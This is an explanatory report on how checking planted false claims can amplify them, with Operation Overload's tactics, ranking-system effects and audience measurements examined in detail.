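# How checking a false claim can spread it, and what automated fact-checkers should do about it

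## What can go wrong when a claim is checked

Fact-checking means finding out whether a public claim is true and publishing the answer with the evidence for it. It grew out of journalism over roughly the last twenty years. *Show Me the Work* (Warren, Shklovski and Augenstein, 2025), an interview study of ten fact-checkers, reports that there were 439 independent professional projects in 111 countries as of May 2024. Some of the claims these projects check come from people who see a strange post and write in to ask whether it is true. Such a message is a verification request. People now send the same question to AI systems, for example by tagging a chatbot under a post on the social network X. Any AI system that answers is an AI checker.

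Some verification requests come from the people who made the fake. A planted fake is false content made and placed so that journalists, fact-checkers or AI systems will find it and react to it. The Russian campaign Operation Overload sends mass emails to newsrooms and fact-checkers. Cardiff University's *Facing the Truth* calls this tactic "flooding" and describes it as a way to use up the recipients' time. The senders may also hope for a mention in the debunk, in which case even a careful and correct debunk may help them.

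In an invented example, a forty-second video appears on X with a national broadcaster's logo in the corner, and a newsreader's voice announces that the government will close twelve hospitals to pay for weapons. The logo is stolen, the voice is synthetic and there is no such plan. Two hundred people have seen the clip when someone emails a fact-checking organisation to ask whether it is real.

### From the request to the reader

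Fact-checkers around the world work in much the same order. Warren and colleagues describe four steps: choosing a claim, searching for evidence, deciding on a verdict, and writing it up. Some studies add distribution, which social media managers usually handle. Intake should be listed as a separate first step, because that is where an attacker enters the process.

At intake, the email about the hospitals arrives in an inbox or a tipline, an account to which the public can forward suspicious material. Tiplines are especially useful for claims that circulate in private WhatsApp groups, which outsiders can't see. Software already monitors social media for checkable claims and does claim matching, which means recognising that a new request concerns a claim somebody has already checked or sent in. *A Generative-AI-Driven Claim Retrieval System Capable of Detecting and Retrieving Claims* (2025)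 describes a system in which one model retrieves the most similar earlier fact-checks, and a language model then removes the irrelevant ones, summarises the rest and can predict a verdict from them. If another organisation debunked the hospital clip last week, the fact-checkers may not need to investigate it themselves.

If nobody has checked the clip, an editor must decide whether it deserves a person's time. *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* (Cunliffe-Jones, O'Leary and colleagues, 2026) reports that the British charity Full Fact considers, among other things, how widely a claim has spread and whether it could damage people's lives. A clip with two hundred views might well have spread too little to justify a check on that ground, yet still be capable of damaging people's lives.

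Fact-checkers investigate a claim by going to primary sources. They phone the broadcaster, look for the original footage in its archive and ask the health ministry whether a closure plan exists. If someone has altered a real broadcast, finding the original is often enough to show that the clip is fake, but audio on its own is much harder to judge. Warren and colleagues observed that automated systems tended to rely instead on secondary material, such as news articles, Wikipedia and existing fact-checks. This is a problem when a fake is so new that nobody has written about it yet.

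Newsrooms usually decide on a verdict as a group. One Polish fact-checker told Warren and colleagues that everyone on the team had to agree before an article went out. A chatbot gives a verdict in seconds, and the quality of its verdicts varies. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) reports that chatbots mostly debunked foreign falsehoods in a test by the American broadcaster NPR and the ratings company NewsGuard. In the same month, several models gave Full Fact (2026) misinformation about fakes in circulation, even after Full Fact had published articles on them.

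Fact-checking organisations do not have to publish every verdict. Full Fact drops some investigations that are inconclusive or find nothing false. When an organisation does publish, software can help with the draft. *DS@GT ARC at CheckThat! 2026* (Truong and Tian, 2026) describes a program that writes a whole article from a claim, a human fact-checker's verdict and a set of source documents. The article then reaches readers through posts and short videos, and sometimes through a platform that labels the original post and shows it to fewer people.

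Fact-checking organisations mostly use AI to speed up particular tasks. The International Fact-Checking Network's *State of the Fact-Checkers Report 2025* (2026) surveyed 141 organisations, and just over half of those that answered the question had built AI tools into their work. About 77% used AI for research, 56% for translation and 31% for writing or editing. Only 5.8% expected AI to take the lead within three years.

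A chatbot that answers under a post starts checking a claim when a user asks and publishes its verdict as soon as it has one. Nobody first decides whether the claim is worth checking or whether the answer is worth publishing. A human editor can stop at either point to avoid spreading a claim that only two hundred people have seen.

### Exposure and belief

Suppose the organisation publishes a careful debunk of the hospital clip, and 40,000 people read it. The headline has to name the claim, and the picture underneath shows the stolen logo with a red cross through it. About two hundred times as many people now know the story. Amplification is a rise in the number of people who meet a false claim, whether or not they believe it, so it has happened here even if every reader is certain that the hospitals are safe. Nearly all of these readers have received a standalone correction, which is one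 seen by someone who had not met the claim before.

In *The Debunking Handbook 2020*, a guide by 22 researchers, Lewandowsky, Cook and colleagues (2020) accept that a correction has to refer to the falsehood. For obscure claims, they advise that "the less said about an unknown myth the better". They question why anyone would publicly correct the claim that earwax dissolves concrete if nobody has heard it.

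Readers may also come to believe the hospital story, partly because of the illusory truth effect, the tendency to judge a statement truer after seeing it before. The leading explanation is that familiar statements are easier to take in, and people mistake that ease for a sign of truth. Someone who saw "twelve hospitals" on a screen in March may find the story a little more plausible in April, without remembering where it came from.

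The effect of repetition on belief is robust but small. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) pooled 182 studies and estimated it at 0.37 standard deviations after correcting for publication bias. When a statement was marked as false the first time people encountered it, repetition on average made them believe it slightly less. Bare labels such as "disputed" did not reliably help, though only five measurements tested this. For the hospital clip, much therefore depends on whether people see the refutation along with the claim. Readers of the debunk see both, but a screenshot cropped from it may show only the claim.

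A backfire effect, which is stronger than lingering familiarity, occurs when a correction leaves people believing the false claim more than if they had never seen the correction. *Searching for the backfire effect* (Swire-Thompson, DeGutis and Lazer, 2020) distinguishes two kinds. Familiarity backfire happens because the correction repeats the claim. For example, a reader of the debunk remembers the claim about the hospitals but forgets that it was false. Worldview backfire happens because the correction threatens a belief the person cares about deeply. A man who is already sure that the government is taking money from the health service to fund the army might read the debunk as a cover-up and become even more sure.

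Amplification concerns how many people see the claim, and backfire concerns how a correction affects its readers, so either can happen without the other. If the organisation sent its debunk only to the original two hundred viewers, the debunk could backfire without amplifying the claim. Experimenters have mostly failed to produce backfire of either kind. In *Can corrections spread misinformation to new audiences?*, Ecker, Lewandowsky and Chadwick (2020) found substantial evidence against familiarity backfire, even for claims that were new to people.

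That is reassuring about people who read the correction, but it doesn't cover those who first hear of the hospital story through the debunk and never reach the verdict. Some of them see only a headline, which may be phrased as a question. Lewandowsky and colleagues cite an experiment in which questions that merely hinted at a conspiracy behind the Zika virus led people to believe in one. Ye and colleagues note earlier work in which repeating a headline did not reliably make it seem truer if it was phrased as a question. The two findings are compatible, since suggesting an idea is different from repeating it, but they leave it unclear whether a headline like "Is the government closing twelve hospitals?" is safe.

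### Ranking and the checker's time

A reaction to a fake can also help it along mechanically, whatever anybody believes. Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, rebuilt the ranking system that X made public in 2023. For each post that might go into a user's feed, a model predicts the probability *p* that the user will like it, repost it, reply to it and so on. The system multiplies each probability by a weight *w* and adds up the results:

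S = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₖpₖ

Posts with a higher score S appear higher in the feed. The 2023 weights were 13.5 for a reply and 0.5 for a like, so a given chance of a reply added 27 times as much to the score as the same chance of a like. In August 2026 X published new weights that cut the reply weight to 5.0, but the score is still a weighted sum of these chances.

This sum counts every reply the same, whether it expresses outrage at the government or points out that the logo is stolen. *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* (2025) points out that replies can signal agreement, disagreement or confusion. If fifty people tag a chatbot under the hospital clip to ask whether it is real, they add fifty replies, and the chatbot may add fifty more. An attacker can buy bots to produce some of this engagement. Organic engagement, meaning the views, likes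 and shares of real users, is harder to buy, but worried people who sincerely ask about the clip provide it for free.

Li and Gao's proposed remedy might make matters worse in this case. They regard replies and quotes as signs of thought, and they would hold back a post until the system predicts enough of them. In their data, replies made up 33.0% of the engagement on posts from low-credibility sources and 46.4% on posts from high-credibility ones, so the rule makes sense in general. But a planted fake with many replies asking for verification could pass for a post that makes people think.

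A debunk can also lead people to unreliable search results. Hardly anyone had searched for "twelve hospitals closure plan" before the clip appeared, so the phrase is a data void, a search term for which little reliable material exists and unreliable pages fill the results. A debunk adds at least one reliable page where there was none, but it also prompts people to search for the phrase. Whether it does more good than harm depends on what else they find.

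Checking one claim also takes time away from checking others. If two people spend two days on the hospital clip, they can't spend those days on a fake cancer cure with a million views. Most fact-checking teams have little spare capacity. In the International Fact-Checking Network's survey, 61.7% of organisations had ten or fewer full-time employees, and 38.3% had cut staff during 2025. Full Fact (2025) says that its team can go through only a tiny fraction of what politicians, newspapers and social media users produce. An attacker with a video generator can add to this work by making thirty versions of the hospital clip in an afternoon, each with a different broadcaster's logo.

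An AI checker is much harder to overwhelm, because it can answer all thirty requests before a person could read the first. But if it answers them in public, it adds thirty more posts about hospital closures for people to see and for the ranking system to count. Automation saves staff time but can increase exposure to the claim, and much of the time saved is lost if a person has to review each answer.

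An attacker can cause three of these harms even when the verdict is correct. Publishing the debunk exposes new people to the claim. The ranking system can start to favour the clip before there is a verdict, because questions about it count as engagement. The checker loses time even if the article never appears. The attacker cannot count on people believing the claim, however, because a clear and correct verdict works against that. Any belief has to come from people who see the clip without the verdict, or from the few whom a good correction fails to persuade. But if the chatbot wrongly declares the hospital clip genuine, the attacker gains support from a source that many people consider neutral.

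### Who sees the answer

Much of the trade-off depends on whether the verdict is a private answer, which only the person who asked can see, or a public reply, which is posted where others can see it. Private answers include a message back through a tipline or a reply in a chatbot's own window.

A private answer to a worried viewer of the hospital clip doesn't introduce the story to anyone new, since the viewer already knows it, and it doesn't add to the reply count under the post. An attacker who asks privately gains very little from a correct answer, beyond using up the effort of producing it, unless they publish a screenshot. But the other 199 viewers learn nothing from a private answer. A public reply can reach them and anyone who finds the clip later, but it also adds to the activity around the clip. That added activity hardly matters for a video that already has two million views, where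 the correction could matter a great deal, but it could outweigh the benefit of the correction for a video with two hundred.

### The cost of saying nothing

Leaving a false claim unchecked can also do harm, because the illusory truth effect applies to uncorrected claims too. If the hospital story keeps circulating and nobody challenges it, it will seem truer each time to people who have no other information. Editors also can't assume that a claim is too silly to catch on. Full Fact's *Why we fact check what we fact check* (2024) defends its articles on carrots from Chernobyl and Bill Gates's "maggot milk" on the ground that some people do believe such things.

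Public corrections can also slow the spread of a fake. On X, users can attach explanatory notes to misleading posts, and *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* estimates that after a note appeared, posts got 21.9% fewer new replies than they otherwise would have. If a correction would slow the hospital clip in the same way, withholding it lets the clip spread faster.

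The harm done by leaving a false claim unanswered varies from claim to claim. Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues assessed 112 fakes and false claims with a confirmed or suspected AI element, all of which Full Fact had written about, and judged that 46 had a substantive potential to cause specific harm. The other 66 had little or none, in 24 cases because too few people believed them. An editor looking at the hospital clip on its first morning does not know which group it will end up in. For a myth that is still largely unknown, Lewandowsky and colleagues recommend monitoring it and preparing a debunk, but not publishing the debunk yet. But the clip may go from two hundred views to two million overnight, and the people who see it in that time will not have seen a correction.

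The same debunk can convince its readers and give the fake publicity, so showing either effect is not enough to tell whether checking helped. That depends on how many people end up believing the hospital story if the checker acts, including those who would otherwise never have heard of it, compared with how many believe it if the checker does not act. When does checking leave fewer people deceived?

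## Investigations of campaigns that ask for their own fakes to be checked

Since at least August 2023, people posing as worried citizens have been emailing newsrooms to ask whether a video or photograph is real, while other accounts in the same campaign spread it online. Antibot4Navalny, a group of Russian activists who track bots, described the campaign's activity on X with the news agency AFP in January 2024 and called it Matryoshka, after the Russian nesting dolls. Microsoft calls it Storm-1679. The Finnish company CheckFirst and the London non-profit Reset Tech later learned of the emails, and Atanasova, Lesplingart and colleagues (2024), in *Operation Overload*, chose that name to cover both the emails and the activity on X.

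Most public knowledge of how the campaign works comes from that investigation and from *Matriochka* (2024), released the same month by VIGINUM, the French agency against foreign digital interference. VIGINUM studied mainly X and Telegram. Atanasova and colleagues also had the emails, which the fact-checkers who received them had shared.

### From Telegram to the inbox

Most fakes start on a small group of Russian-language Telegram channels. They are usually videos of up to two minutes, with stock footage, royalty-free music, subtitles and a stolen logo. One video with the logo of the German broadcaster BR24 claimed that a Ukrainian refugee had stolen tropical fish from the Berlin Aquarium, eaten them and been hospitalized with food poisoning. The photograph of the "refugee" came from a Russian dating site. Atanasova and colleagues collected over 150 such videos, and more than 85% of them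 carried the logo of a real Western news outlet.

The campaign also produces photographs of graffiti that nobody painted. A forensics researcher at Ghent University examined 53 of these for the investigation and found signs of forgery in 42, though in ten cases the signs were weak. The makers often combine formats, which Atanasova and colleagues call "content amalgamation". For example, they place a doctored graffiti photograph beside a fake screenshot of *Le Parisien* reporting on it, so a fact-checker has to disprove both the graffiti and the article.

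The Telegram channels do not seem to pick up this material independently. In one case, three of them posted the same image within one second, about fifteen seconds after somebody first uploaded it to Telegram.

The fake then appears on Russian social networks and Kremlin-aligned websites, including the Pravda network, a group of sites that republish pro-Russian material in many languages. By the time a journalist searches for the story, it can be found in several places and can look as though it spread by itself.

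The fake then moves from Telegram to X. VIGINUM traced three fakes and found that they first appeared on X between just under two days and almost five days after they first appeared on Telegram. On X, two or three accounts, which VIGINUM calls "seeders", post the fake within a few minutes of each other. About 30 to 45 minutes later, two or three other accounts begin sharing a seeder's post in replies to each target's newest post, usually with a request to check whether it is true. They post a reply about every 45 seconds, generally for several hours. Each operation reaches between 50 and 150 targets, including news agencies, broadcasters, fact-checking teams and individual journalists. VIGINUM counted at least 90 operations between September 2023 and June 2024.

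People probably ran these accounts by hand. VIGINUM points to the pace of the replies and to mistakes that a program would be unlikely to make. One account pasted text that a second account was using in the same operation. Another sent its request to a user called "lobs", apparently mistaking it for the French magazine *Le Nouvel Obs*. The accounts also worked through each country's targets in the same order every time, as if from a list.

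Some of the accounts had probably been bought from a company that sells them, and others taken from their rightful owners. One had belonged to a teenager in Puerto Rico who stopped posting in 2014. In 2023, someone used it to ask journalists to verify a video. An account used to introduce one fake is often used to spread the next, and then stops posting.

The emails come last. They have short subject lines ("Please check", "For inspection"), and nearly all come from Gmail addresses made up of a name and a number. Each briefly describes a rumour and gives a few links. In the emails that Atanasova and colleagues analysed, 175 links led to Telegram and 53 to X. Several organisations would receive the same message. The senders worked from Monday to Friday and took Western bank holidays off, and nothing arrived over the Ascension weekend in May 2024.

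A reply on X spreads the fake a little, because anyone reading the thread can see it. An email doesn't spread it beyond the recipient unless the recipient publishes something, so sending hundreds of emails makes sense only if the senders want to take up the recipients' time, reach their readers, or both.

### Emails, targets and fakes since 2024

Twenty organisations gave Atanasova and colleagues 221 emails. The researchers also gathered over 250 fakes from August 2023 to April 2024 and mapped 100 X accounts that had spread them. Those accounts had tagged over 800 organisations in more than 75 countries, and nearly 70% of the tagged accounts belonged to journalists, news outlets or fact-checkers.

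The number of emails is a minimum because it covers only organisations that cooperated and had kept their messages. Debunk.org alone received 120 emails, which it analysed in *Operation “Overload”*. The 800 organisations include some that the campaign did not choose, because a reply on X automatically tags every account mentioned in the original post. VIGINUM counted only the accounts whose own posts had received a reply and found a little over 500. Indicator, a publication about online deception, says the campaign emailed more than 800 fact-checkers and newsrooms, but the 800 are accounts tagged on X.

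In a September 2024 update, CheckFirst noted that the operators had carried on after the first investigation was published and were turning to the American presidential election. A 2025 update, CheckFirst's *Operation Overload*, counted over 700 emails and nearly 600 separate fakes since September 2024, which used the identities of more than 180 people and institutions. Reader Supported News' *A Pro-Russia Disinformation Campaign Is Using Free AI Tools* gives the exact number of fakes as 587 in eight months and reports that the researchers believed AI tools had helped make most of them. The first investigation had found just over 250 in about nine months. Better monitoring may explain some of the increase, but free AI tools made it much easier to produce several versions of one story.

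Many of the newer fakes imitate voices. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a think tank that studies extremism and disinformation, reviewed 135 items from the first quarter of 2025. The items impersonated more than 80 organisations, mostly by using stolen logos or manipulating the voices of people who worked there. By then the campaign had also started posting on the social network Bluesky, and it later added TikTok. In ISD's samples, X had removed 20% of the campaign's posts in the first quarter of 2025 and 73% in the second, while TikTok and Bluesky removed over 90%.

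The extra emails did not necessarily take more of fact-checkers' time, so the number of emails is a poor measure of how many hours the campaign consumes. SEE Check's *Operation Overload in SEE* reports that fact-checkers in Southeast Europe kept receiving them but were much less affected, because they had learned to recognise the campaign. A newsroom that knows the pattern can set a message aside without investigating the video, if it accepts the risk of occasionally ignoring a real citizen.

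In the summer of 2026 the campaign turned to regional and local elections in Germany. Smirnova and Meyer (2026), in *Desinformation vor Landtagswahlen*, documented 141 different videos between 30 June and 28 August for CeMAS, a German centre that monitors disinformation. They judged it highly probable that all the videos belonged to Operation Overload. The videos contained false claims about 53 politicians, including accusations of murder, corruption, fraud and addiction. DW, the German international broadcaster, asked the police about one candidate accused of murder in the videos, and a spokesperson replied that the candidate was not under investigation.

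Maristany de las Casas (2026), in *An old dog with no new tricks*, found 269 posts on X about the same elections, counting posts rather than distinct videos. Much of the campaign's work was careless. The fakes mostly impersonated German outlets, yet only seven of the posts were in German. A Spanish post gave a candidate's party as the "SvDP", from the Russian name for Germany's Free Democratic Party (FDP). All the posts appeared on weekdays, as the emails had two years earlier.

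About 40% of the videos seemed to have AI voiceovers. Some of these began with genuine clips of celebrities, such as Sarah Jessica Parker and Mike Tyson, from Cameo, a website where fans pay for personal video greetings. After a few seconds, the picture changed to stock footage while a synthetic copy of the celebrity's voice attacked Chancellor Friedrich Merz. Because the celebrity is off screen by then, the operators don't have to fake lip movements. They can also reuse clips. One video of the actor James Marsters was used in a campaign against weapons for Ukraine and later in another for dividing Germany.

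The campaign targeted more than the German elections. According to The Insider, a Russian investigative outlet, VIGINUM told AFP in August 2026 that it had linked the campaign with high confidence to fakes about the French presidential candidate Gabriel Attal.

### What the senders want

Atanasova and colleagues think the campaign tries to exhaust fact-checkers and gain publicity through their debunks. They add that a nuanced verdict such as "partially true" could lend a fake some credibility. VIGINUM, by contrast, thinks the main aim is to discredit Western media and fact-checkers, and that reaching an audience is secondary. As evidence, it cites the posts' tiny audiences, such as 720 views in eight days for a graffiti fake that the operators had pushed at 162 accounts.

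The differences between these aims matter to a fact-checker. Senders who mainly want to waste time fail when the recipient recognises the email quickly. If they want publicity, a prompt and correct debunk gives them what they want. Senders who want to embarrass fact-checkers gain most from a wrong verdict, which makes speed dangerous. The same campaign could pursue all of these aims at once, and its operators may not much mind which one works.

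The most direct evidence that the operators wanted publicity is an exchange from February 2024. A journalist at the German outlet CORRECTIV replied to one of the senders with an assessment of the stories. The sender answered from the same Gmail address, professed respect for CORRECTIV's judgment, and asked whether its work could "be seen by as many people as possible". Atanasova and colleagues treat this as proof that the operators wanted coverage even if it debunked the stories.

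That puts it too strongly, because a sincere reader who had just learned that a video was fake might make the same request, and a propagandist posing as one would want to sound sincere. Still, the sender was taking part in a campaign that was spreading these fakes, and anyone who wanted people to believe them should have hoped that CORRECTIV would not publish its findings. Indicator describes CheckFirst's account of the motives as speculation, but it too treats this kind of eagerness as evidence for the publicity theory.

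The timing of posts offers weaker support. Atanasova and colleagues found that posts about one fake peaked as fact-checkers published their debunks, and that the posts then stopped. Weeks later the fake reappeared now and then, possibly to prompt another round of checks. But fact-checkers tend to publish when a claim is most active, so a peak then would be unsurprising even if the operators ignored debunks.

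VIGINUM also observed that after some media outlets answered the requests on X or published an analysis of the fakes, the operators targeted them heavily. VIGINUM interprets this as an attempt to overwhelm the outlets' capacity to investigate. If that is right, the operators learn from a reply which outlets are paying attention, even when the reply gives the fake no publicity.

### Debunks in the Social Design Agency's files

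Leaked documents from the Social Design Agency, a Russian PR firm under American, British and EU sanctions, offer some insight into the motives of those who run such campaigns. The agency was one of the main organisations behind Doppelgänger, a campaign that began in 2022 and published false articles on copies of real news websites. Pamment and Tsurtsumia (2025), in *Beyond Operation Doppelgänger*, studied more than 3,000 of the agency's documents for Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency. They concluded that outsiders had overestimated Doppelgänger's impact, and that the Social Design Agency had exploited countermeasures to strengthen its own position. The term "countermeasures" would cover sanctions and account removals as well as debunks.

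The Insider later obtained hacked correspondence between the agency and the Russian Presidential Administration, the office that supports the president. *Putin's "Doppelgängers"* (Lyndell, 2026) describes a folder that the agency's staff compiled for the Administration, titled "Collection of publications on the work of the Doppelgänger group". The folder held American politicians' reposts of an invented story about a yacht belonging to President Zelensky's circle, along with efforts to debunk it.

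VSquare describes a cache that reporters at Delfi Estonia obtained and shared with other media. Gnida Project, a group of open-source investigators, examined leaked files from the agency, including internal chat messages, in *Recent Social Design Agency leak points to Storm-1516 coordination*. Storm-1516 is another Russian campaign, which plants invented scandals on websites that it often sets up for a single story. Gnida Project found that an official in the Presidential Administration had shared two internal reports on such stories, one of them on "successes in Armenia". Both reports emphasized debunks and their reach. In the same chat, the recipient sent the official a DW article with the comment "they're writing about us", which may express pride or alarm. The article was about the arrest of people in Germany suspected of blocking the exhaust pipes of several hundred cars and leaving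 stickers that pointed to the Greens.

Some Russian propagandists record debunks of their fakes and include the figures in reports of success to the people who pay them. This is good evidence that they value the attention but poor evidence that it helps them with the public, because a contractor has every reason to present any coverage as an achievement. A debunk is useful for this because it is a public document in which a respectable organisation confirms that the fake existed and that somebody important noticed it. An operator could therefore benefit from a debunk even if it left every reader better informed.

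However, the leaked reports are about Doppelgänger and Storm-1516. They apply to Operation Overload only to the extent that the same people, or people with the same incentives, run it.

### Who runs the campaign

Firm evidence shows that this is one coordinated operation, that it serves Russian interests, and that nearly all its material appears first on Russian-language channels. Accounts act in sequence, and newsrooms in different countries receive identical emails. One email to CORRECTIV was partly in Russian, while other organisations got the same text in English.

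VIGINUM considered it only probable that the operators on X also sent the emails, and it had no technical evidence connecting those operators to whoever made the fakes for Telegram. Some of the Telegram channels may simply have posted the fakes for money. One advertised a go-between for commercial deals, who offered paid posts on his own channel.

Investigators are most cautious about saying who runs Overload. Smirnova and Meyer note that researchers at Clemson University and the Swedish agency presume a connection with the Social Design Agency and its partner company Struktura. The evidence is that the tactics and distribution networks overlap with those of Doppelgänger, and that a Telegram channel that spreads Overload's fakes also appears in a leaked presentation from "Centre S", a body that the Social Design Agency's files mention in connection with work for the Presidential Administration.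 VIGINUM had drawn attention to the same channel in 2024. The several organisations that point to the agency therefore rely partly on the same clue, which makes their agreement weaker evidence than it seems.

An investigator interviewed by VSquare also suspected that Overload and Doppelgänger were organisationally related, because they share infrastructure, but distinguished them by how they behave. The security company Recorded Future (2025) goes further and describes a group of operations that includes both campaigns as "at least partially Kremlin-funded". In August 2026, the Ukrainian news site LB.ua (2026) wrote that nobody had still officially proven a direct link to the Kremlin. It added that Gnida Project ties the campaign to Storm-1516.

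It seems reasonable to treat Overload as a Russian operation and the Social Design Agency's involvement as probable, while leaving open who gives the orders. A newsroom can handle a suspicious email without settling that question. Attribution matters more for understanding the campaign's motive, because the documents about counting debunks come from the agency's circle.

### Fake fact-checks

Propagandists also imitate fact-checkers. Euronews (2025) examined the Global Fact-Checking Network (GFCN), a Russian project whose charter requires contributors to be objective and keep their opinions out of their work. Euronews found that a published article nevertheless included its author's personal positions. Another listed contributor was the African Initiative, which presents itself as a news agency but has been classified by VIGINUM as the main vehicle for Russian disinformation in Africa.

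Operation Overload mostly uses the names of real investigators instead. Atanasova and colleagues found seven videos, most with the BBC's logo, that credited the investigative group Bellingcat with research it had never done. In September 2026, DW reported on a video claiming that a German journalist who covers disinformation had "obtained evidence" of plans to rig an election. He had reported no such thing. These videos exploit people's trust in fact-checkers and give fact-checkers another false story to deny.

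Some of these campaigns debunk a claim that nobody made. A propagandist takes old footage of an explosion, adds a caption presenting it as a new Russian missile strike, and then publishes the result as a Ukrainian fake that he has caught. The footage really is old, so anyone who checks it will find the original. Viewers receive a standalone correction, as the propagandist intended, and come away thinking that Ukrainians fake their evidence. They may then doubt a genuine video of the next strike.

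One video from Overload's makers carried the logo of the French newspaper *20 Minutes* and claimed that a fact-checking journalist at the broadcaster France 24 had paid an artist to paint anti-Zelensky graffiti in Western cities so that her team could blame Russia for it. Anyone who believed this would see each new debunk of the graffiti as further proof against her.

Fake fact-checks are a particular problem for claim matching. Software that looks for earlier verdicts on a claim may retrieve one from the GFCN, with a headline, a ruling and a list of evidence. The format alone doesn't show that the fact-check is fake, so the software may accept it unless somebody has decided in advance which publishers to trust.

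### The missing audience

Investigators can watch accounts, collect emails and, with luck, read the operators' own reports, but readers are much harder to observe. Atanasova and colleagues found about 250 articles by fact-checkers and other media about a sample of some 50 fakes, and they argue that heavy coverage makes a story seem truer through the illusory truth effect. But they did not ask anyone who had read the articles what they believed. Recorded Future (2024) cites the same 250 articles as a sign of the campaign's "moderate success" in its first months. By that measure, every debunk is an equal success for Russia, no matter how many people read it or whether it persuaded them.

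Maristany de las Casas suspects that the campaign's own posts reach few real people unless the media or others amplify them, since much of the visible engagement appears to be inauthentic. If so, people who see these fakes may see most of them through journalists and fact-checkers. The sender who wrote to CORRECTIV appeared to want this, but it could also mean that a great many people read a clear refutation of a video they would otherwise never have seen, without being harmed. Finding out whether the coverage did harm starts with measuring how many real people saw the fakes and how many saw only the debunks.

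## Measurements of how far fakes and debunks travel

Most of Operation Overload's fakes seem to reach few real people. ISD's *Stolen voices* (2025) covers 135 items from early 2025, only one of which gained substantial organic engagement on X. Bots supplied most of the likes and shares on the others, all within a single minute soon after a post went up. The bots also promoted cryptocurrency and pro-China posts.

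ISD's *Operation Overload's underwhelming influence and evolving tactics* (2025) found much the same in the next quarter. It covered about 300 accounts on X, Bluesky and TikTok, and the analysts saw no notable organic engagement on the posts that were still online. On Bluesky, where they detected no bots, posts averaged less than one like each.

By then all three platforms were removing most of the sampled posts. Removal limits a fake's audience but also makes that audience harder to measure, because outsiders usually can't tell how many people saw a post before it disappeared. Engagement on X fades quickly, so a post removed after two days may already have reached most of the people it was going to reach. One of the campaign's TikTok accounts, which posed as a Euronews journalist, had collected nearly 300,000 views, though some or all may have been fake.

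X does not always remove a fake when its victim complains. Eric Stehr, a Left Party candidate in the German state of Saxony-Anhalt, told DW for *Russian disinformation targets German elections* (2026) that he had asked X to take down one of the videos about him, and X replied that it saw no reason to.

### The USAID video

The one item that spread widely carried the logo of the American celebrity channel E! News. It claimed that USAID, the US government's foreign aid agency, had paid Hollywood actors to visit Ukraine, including $20 million to Angelina Jolie and $4 million to Ben Stiller.

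The Insider's *Fake video about USAID shutdown shared by Elon Musk* dates the campaign's first fake about the agency to 3 February 2025. On 5 February, an anonymous right-leaning account with more than 700,000 followers posted the celebrity video on X. Elon Musk, who had 220 million followers and was then attacking USAID almost daily, reposted it, and Donald Trump Jr. shared it after him. Oremus and Jiménez, who reconstructed the sequence for *The Washington Post*, also quote a Clemson University researcher who said pro-Russian influencers with real followings had spread the video first.

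The debunks came later. Stiller called the story "lies coming from Russian media" on 5 February, after Musk's repost, according to the Kyiv Independent's *'Russian media lies'*. Olga Robinson, a BBC Verify editor, debunked the video the same day in an X post where she already described it as viral. Check Your Fact's *E! News Did Not Report USAID Paid Celebrities Millions To Visit Ukraine* (2025) reproduces her post. E! News disowned the video in a 6 February email to Lead Stories, which published *E! News Did Not Report Celebrities Paid By USAID To Visit Ukraine* (2025). X users also flagged the video with a Community Note.

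Meduza's *Elon Musk and Trump Jr. repost fake E! News video about USAID* (2025), published on 6 February, reported that the post had 3.8 million views. Three months later, ISD reported 4.2 million. If both refer to the same post, about nine-tenths of its views came within roughly a day of Musk's repost, when few debunks existed. Fact-checkers therefore can't have started the spread, and at most they added a small share of the views later. They were still debunking the video weeks afterwards. Full Fact's *Video claiming Hollywood stars paid to visit Ukraine is fake* (2025), about a copy on Facebook, is dated 24 February.

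The Insider reports a much higher total "reach" of over 25 million, which adds 13 million views of the video to 12 million views of a thread summarising it. But many people may have seen both, and one person can view a post several times. These figures also don't measure how many people believed the story.

Around the same time, the campaign was emailing fact-checkers in Southeast Europe about USAID, but none of the examples in SEE Check's article mentions the actors. They concern Ukrainian biolabs, Google and the Vatican. The tactic of asking for debunks therefore played no visible part in the campaign's greatest known success on X, which depended on a few people with huge audiences who wanted the story to be true. If fact-checkers had stayed silent to avoid publicising the story, they would have left millions of viewers without a correction and kept the claim from very few people.

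### Views without viewers

A view count records how often a platform displayed a post, whether or not a person was looking, so someone who controls many automated accounts can easily raise it. Likes and reposts are almost as easy to fake. Comments take more work because each has to be plausible, so people who run fake accounts often skip them.

Analysts look for the resulting imbalances. Maristany de las Casas's study of the German election fakes shows a post that went from nine views just after publication to 114,600 a few minutes later. Another post, from an account with two followers and no other posts, had 110,200 views, 405 likes and no comments.

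Having zero comments is stranger than having 405 likes, which would not look odd alone. *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*, by Slaughter and colleagues, gives average figures for thousands of misleading posts. At the same rates, a post with 110,200 views would have about 560 likes and 85 replies. The comparison is only approximate, because those were mostly posts from 2023 with far larger audiences.

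Timing also reveals bots. Maristany de las Casas tracked the likes on one post with a monitoring tool and found that they all arrived in a single spike within an hour of publication. In 2025 ISD had identified two bot networks on X. One made all its reposts within the same minute, while the other made exactly one repost per minute for hours. On TikTok, some of the campaign's accounts had more likes than views, in one case nearly ten times as many.

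These signs reveal careless manipulation, but an operator who spaced out the reposts irregularly and used a language model to write comments would be harder to spot. Analysts also can't use the signs to work out how many views are real. Maristany de las Casas therefore inferred that few real people see the posts directly from several clues, without a count of real viewers. Julia Smirnova of CeMAS reached a similar view of the campaign's videos, calling their reach "mostly inauthentic" in an email to DW.

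Inflated view counts can mislead fact-checkers in particular. DW found that many of the German fakes had tens of thousands of views. An editor who chooses what to check by popularity could easily take that as a reason to publish a debunk, which would help the operators even if the public never believed the counts.

### Who reads debunks

Researchers have mostly measured the spread of debunks by counting articles rather than readers. Atanasova and colleagues found 250 debunking articles, or about five per fake, though some fakes attracted dozens. They thought the total would be at least two or three times higher if they included all the fakes they had collected. Ukrainian and other Eastern European organisations were among the most active debunkers.

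*Debunking in a World of Tribes* (Zollo, Bessi and colleagues, 2015), one of the largest studies of the audience for debunks, tracked how 54 million American Facebook users reacted to 47,780 posts from debunking pages between 2010 and 2014. The researchers classed users as polarised towards conspiracy content if at least 95% of their likes went to conspiracy pages rather than science pages. Of the 9,790,906 such users, 117,736 (about 1.2%) had interacted with a debunking post.

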